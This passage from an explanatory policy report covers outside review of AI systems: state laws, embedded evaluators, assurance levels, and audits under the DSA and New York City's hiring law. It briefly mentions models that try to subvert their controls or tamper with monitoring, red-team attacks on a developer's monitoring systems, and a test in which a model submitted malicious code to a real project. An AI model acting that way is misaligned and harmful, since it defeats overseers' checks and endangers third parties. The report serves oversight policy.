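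| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Yearly impact assessments by deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to June 2026, then apparently replaced | How serious a risk of discrimination is, and what to do about it |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they take national and international standards into account, though they don't have to adopt any particular standard. The published commitments are enforceable, and a developer that fails to test for a risk it said it would test for can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This weakens the law, because developers can reduce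 their legal risk by keeping their commitments vague.

The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A patient bleeding during surgery falls far below that threshold. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

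New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. This deadline is harder to meet than California's, but it gives the state a better chance of reacting while the danger lasts.

Colorado's 2024 law came closest to requiring the kind of assessment the Swedish hospital carries out. Organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or health care, would have had to assess each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, covering its purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. The law also gave voluntary standards a role much like their role in Europe, because an organisation that discovered and corrected a violation could have defended itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

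Businesses objected to the cost, and after attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, the Colorado legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. The legislature then appears to have replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that drops the yearly assessment and relies on notices and explanations to the people affected by a decision. A hospital in Denver should check the current text before planning around either version. If the assessment duty has gone, a patient there may learn that AI played a part in a decision, but the law will not have required anyone to check beforehand whether the system works equally well for patients like them.

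## Review by outsiders

The people who assessed the hospital's chatbot also wanted to launch it. They chose the test questions, marked the replies and rated the harms, and each time they could have favoured the answer that kept the project on schedule, perhaps without noticing. An external review can correct some of such bias. How much depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and on what terms.

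### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine the system, the written assessment, or the way the organisation works.

| What they examine | At the hospital | What they need to see | What they still won't know after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Pharmacists from a university put new questions to the chatbot in both languages | The exact version that patients use | Whether the hospital will notice when the chatbot changes |
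| The assessment report | A doctor from another hospital checks whether the ratings follow from the evidence | The marked replies and interview notes behind the report | Whether there are harms that nobody thought of |
| The organisation's process | An auditor checks whether a nurse really reads conversations every week | Logs, minutes, and staff who can speak freely | Whether the Somali advice is correct |

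All three jobs require access, independence, competence, criteria for judging the results and freedom to publish, and a review can fail if any one is missing. Access to a demonstration version is little use if patients get a different one. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the software company has a reason to judge its chatbot leniently. An expert on hacking may know nothing about blood thinners. Without clear criteria, such as a rule that leaving out a necessary warning counts as harmful, the reviewer and the hospital will argue about what the result means.

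Freedom to publish matters most to people who see only the published reviews. Suppose ten hospitals commission reviews of the same chatbot, and the software company blocks publication of the four unfavourable ones. An eleventh hospital will find only the six favourable reviews.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, places assessments on two scales. One is scope, from the broadest inquiry to the narrowest:

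| Scope | What the reviewer does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | A patients' group uses the chatbot for a week and notes whatever worries it |
| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | A consultant goes through NIST's twelve headings |
| Focused | Investigates one harm in several ways | Researchers study why Somali speakers get worse advice |
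| Specific | Measures one harm with a defined test | Pharmacists check whether harmful replies stay below 1% in each language |

The other scale is independence. At the low end, an organisation assesses itself, which at least gives the assessors full access. In the middle, a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider verifies particular claims. At the high end, nobody restricts what the reviewers ask or how they describe their findings. Few reviewers who rely on a company for access have that freedom.

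The two scales are largely separate, so the hospital could ask complete strangers to run a very narrow test. Narrow tests are good at forcing decisions, because a result of 4% against a limit of 1% is hard to ignore. But Bogen warns against making tests specific at the expense of broader inquiry. If the hospital paid only for the test in the last row, it would never learn about the husband who reads his wife's messages.

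### Contracted evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had the same access as ordinary users. They usually worked under confidential contracts and looked at a model only once. Developers' reports sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model take shape in training and talk to staff directly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in a pilot that the company announced in November. The terms of the first arrangements differ a good deal:

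| Developer | Evaluator | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with company equipment and workspace; METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Tests models and safeguards; Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which studies AI deception | Six people for four months; they look for models that try to subvert their own controls or their successors' |
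| OpenAI | Transluce, a research organisation | Six weeks on site; reviews OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports one useful concession, the team's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to show the team something important, readers could at least learn of the gap.

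More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and developers to use several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. They also say a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, make payment depend on the findings, or do other significant business with it. Accenture, which helps businesses and governments to deploy AI, might not meet the last condition if its other dealings with Anthropic count as significant.

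There is some evidence that this kind of review finds problems. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR also published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR could use, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on such material. These are individual cases reported by the reviewer itself, so they can't show how often outsiders miss a problem.

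### Government institutes, researchers and accredited auditors

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and they can work with classified information about weapons. Their weakness is that developers have mostly given them access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can compel access, and in November 2026 it turned to a consortium for technical help. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) lists the members as the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Capgemini will model cyber risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance, and carry out technical assessments when the AI Office asks for them.

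Woollacott reports that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits of highly capable models before deployment. For now, the programme covers only cyberattacks. The AI Office should also ask the two consulting firms about their other clients, because the worry about Accenture applies to them too.

Independent researchers can choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they usually see only what the public sees. For example, they could show that a chatbot gives bad advice in Somali, but not whether its developer knew about the problem. A developer could also close their accounts or threaten legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice.

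An accredited auditor is one whose competence a recognised body has checked. Such auditors already certify management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no settled equivalent for auditing the safety of leading AI models. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. Their example is the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies.

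### Levels of assurance

If one auditor spends three weeks with a model and another spends a year inside the company, both can report that they found no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much such a statement is worth:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems that nobody mentioned | $300,000–600,000 |
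| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant messages, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
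| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, because two rival governments that agreed to limit AI would each expect the other to cheat.

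The level describes the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the system. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The hospital would therefore learn very little from seeing "AAL-2" on a sales brochure until it had read the audit's conclusion.

At higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might find that the software company's standard chatbot handles questions about overdoses well, but the hospital might use a customised version without the filter that produced that result. The filter might also be removed a month after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold, much like the hospital's own triggers for reassessment.

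The new embedded evaluators have access to staff and internal information similar to that required by AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues expected that level to become practical in early to mid-2026, so their forecast was close. However, a six-week review of one company's alignment tests is shorter and narrower than AAL-2 requires.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody has compared audits at different levels to see how many more problems the expensive ones find. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their experience is useful, but they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

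### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has a few years' experience with compulsory audits of online platforms, though not of AI developers. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

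The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also can't have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the year before the audit. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

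The first reports, published in late 2024, included negative findings as well as positive ones, so auditors were evidently willing to criticise the companies that paid them. A single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one fault in its advertising archive would get the same overall opinion as a platform that neglects children's safety. Readers have to go through the individual findings to tell the two apart.

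Auditors' lack of criteria for judging compliance may be a bigger problem than the payment arrangement, which critics object to. The Act requires platforms to assess risks "diligently" and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but does not say how an auditor should recognise either. The platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an auditor with no better criteria can easily end up checking only whether the platform followed its own method.

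An audit may also achieve little by itself. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta failed to reduce the risk of scam advertisements, even though yearly audits were compulsory for most of the period concerned. The auditors may have found the problem, but they can only recommend changes, not order them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The law could cover a language model that scores job applications.

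The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool recommends people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and it recommends 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The women's impact ratio is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a discrimination case.

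The ratio covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal agency's claim that it used software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the city's law wouldn't have to cover age. In another example, a reporter tried an AI interview tool, answered in German, and got 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the tool made that kind of mistake equally often for every group, it would have a perfect impact ratio.

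Compliance seems poor, although its exact level is unknown. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18, fewer than 5%. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits may well look better than the unpublished ones.

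In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate checks of the audits themselves. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

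The city's experience is a warning about narrow, lightly enforced audits rather than evidence that audits can't work. It also doesn't show whether applicants were treated more fairly, because that would require hiring data from before and after the law.

### Should outside review be compulsory?

Since June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory testing of leading models by qualified third parties. The Decoder reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that a government agency could block models that pose unacceptable risks, as regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes "testing and auditing" and embedded evaluators among five principles for US legislation.

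Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation has some merit, because a million-dollar audit is a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Legislators can deal with most of the problem by exempting small developers, as California's law does for its main duties.

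Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, includes standards and licensing.

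Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expects unlicensed auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply of Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft bill translates existing ideas into legal language and leaves out some things the company would like to see in law. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

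Bullock's objection is convincing, and New York's experience supports it, because the city's department reviewed audits badly even under a much simpler law. A licence could also shut out small nonprofits that can't afford the paperwork. Temporary licences for organisations with a good record would be a reasonable compromise and fit better with Amodei's own call for "qualified" third parties.

Evaluators' findings would also carry little weight under the draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings hardly influence decisions.

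A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and it has divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports.

International promises are much weaker. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of the Paris Call of 9 November, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. One passage commits signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But the commitment specific to developers is to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that allows no outside evaluation could argue that this is its existing practice. Stanciuc (2026)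 reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth, and the "where appropriate" clause is a good example of this.

### Confidentiality and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A full report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a description of its training would help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedded evaluators as a solution, because they can study the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors have long worked in much the same way.

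Outside review works only if the developer can't use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's right to require redactions. Using that right is reasonable for instructions for making a weapon, but not for a missed safety deadline. The evaluator should be free to say that it removed something, roughly what kind of information it was, and whether it agreed with the removal.

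OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies such a period, because publishing sooner would tell criminals about a weakness they could still exploit. This period needs a deadline, however, or the developer can delay publication by not finishing the repair.

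Outside reviewers also create security risks. A spy could bribe anyone with access to a model's internals, or a thief could steal their laptop. Having reviewers use company equipment in a secure room on site reduces this risk, as does showing the most sensitive files to only one or two members of the team. Tests can also affect systems outside the test environment. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. Reviewers therefore need to contain their tests as carefully as developers do, and somebody should check that they have.

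### Payment and the supply of reviewers

An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one developer can hardly afford to lose that client. It can protect the contract without lying, by choosing a slightly easier test or writing "room for improvement" where "dangerous" would be more accurate. A ban on tying payment to the result doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator still wants next year's contract.

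Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. With a pooled fund, every developer would pay a levy and an independent board would assign the evaluators, so an evaluator wouldn't lose a client by writing a harsh report. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors' funding to come from a source other than the audited company. At AAL-2, they would require only that auditors have several sources of income and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers.

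An evaluator funded by the government could become reluctant to criticise a system that the government wants to use. A mixture of funding sources is probably safer than any single one.

Skilled reviewers are scarce, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose six developers each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took six people six weeks. The work would add up to 648 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time reviewers. If each evaluation took four months instead, it would keep six teams, or 36 people, busy all year. A whole industry might find that many reviewers, but few people know enough about both biological weapons and language models to join such a team.

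Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluations. This money could help train more reviewers, but training takes time, and a law requiring deep audits immediately might lead to shallow ones by whoever was available. The EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from outside review if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. Legislators could also phase in the requirements, starting with light reviews of the most capable models.

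None of these reviewers is likely to visit a Swedish hospital, and a small hospital couldn't afford even the lowest price in Brundage and colleagues' table. It could instead exchange reviews with another hospital. Each would send a pharmacist, a nurse and an interpreter to the other hospital for a week to test its chatbot with their own questions, read its assessment and talk to its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models in a similar exchange. The two hospitals might be too lenient with each other or miss the same problems, so they should agree in advance to publish both reports and to ask a patients' group to choose some of the questions.
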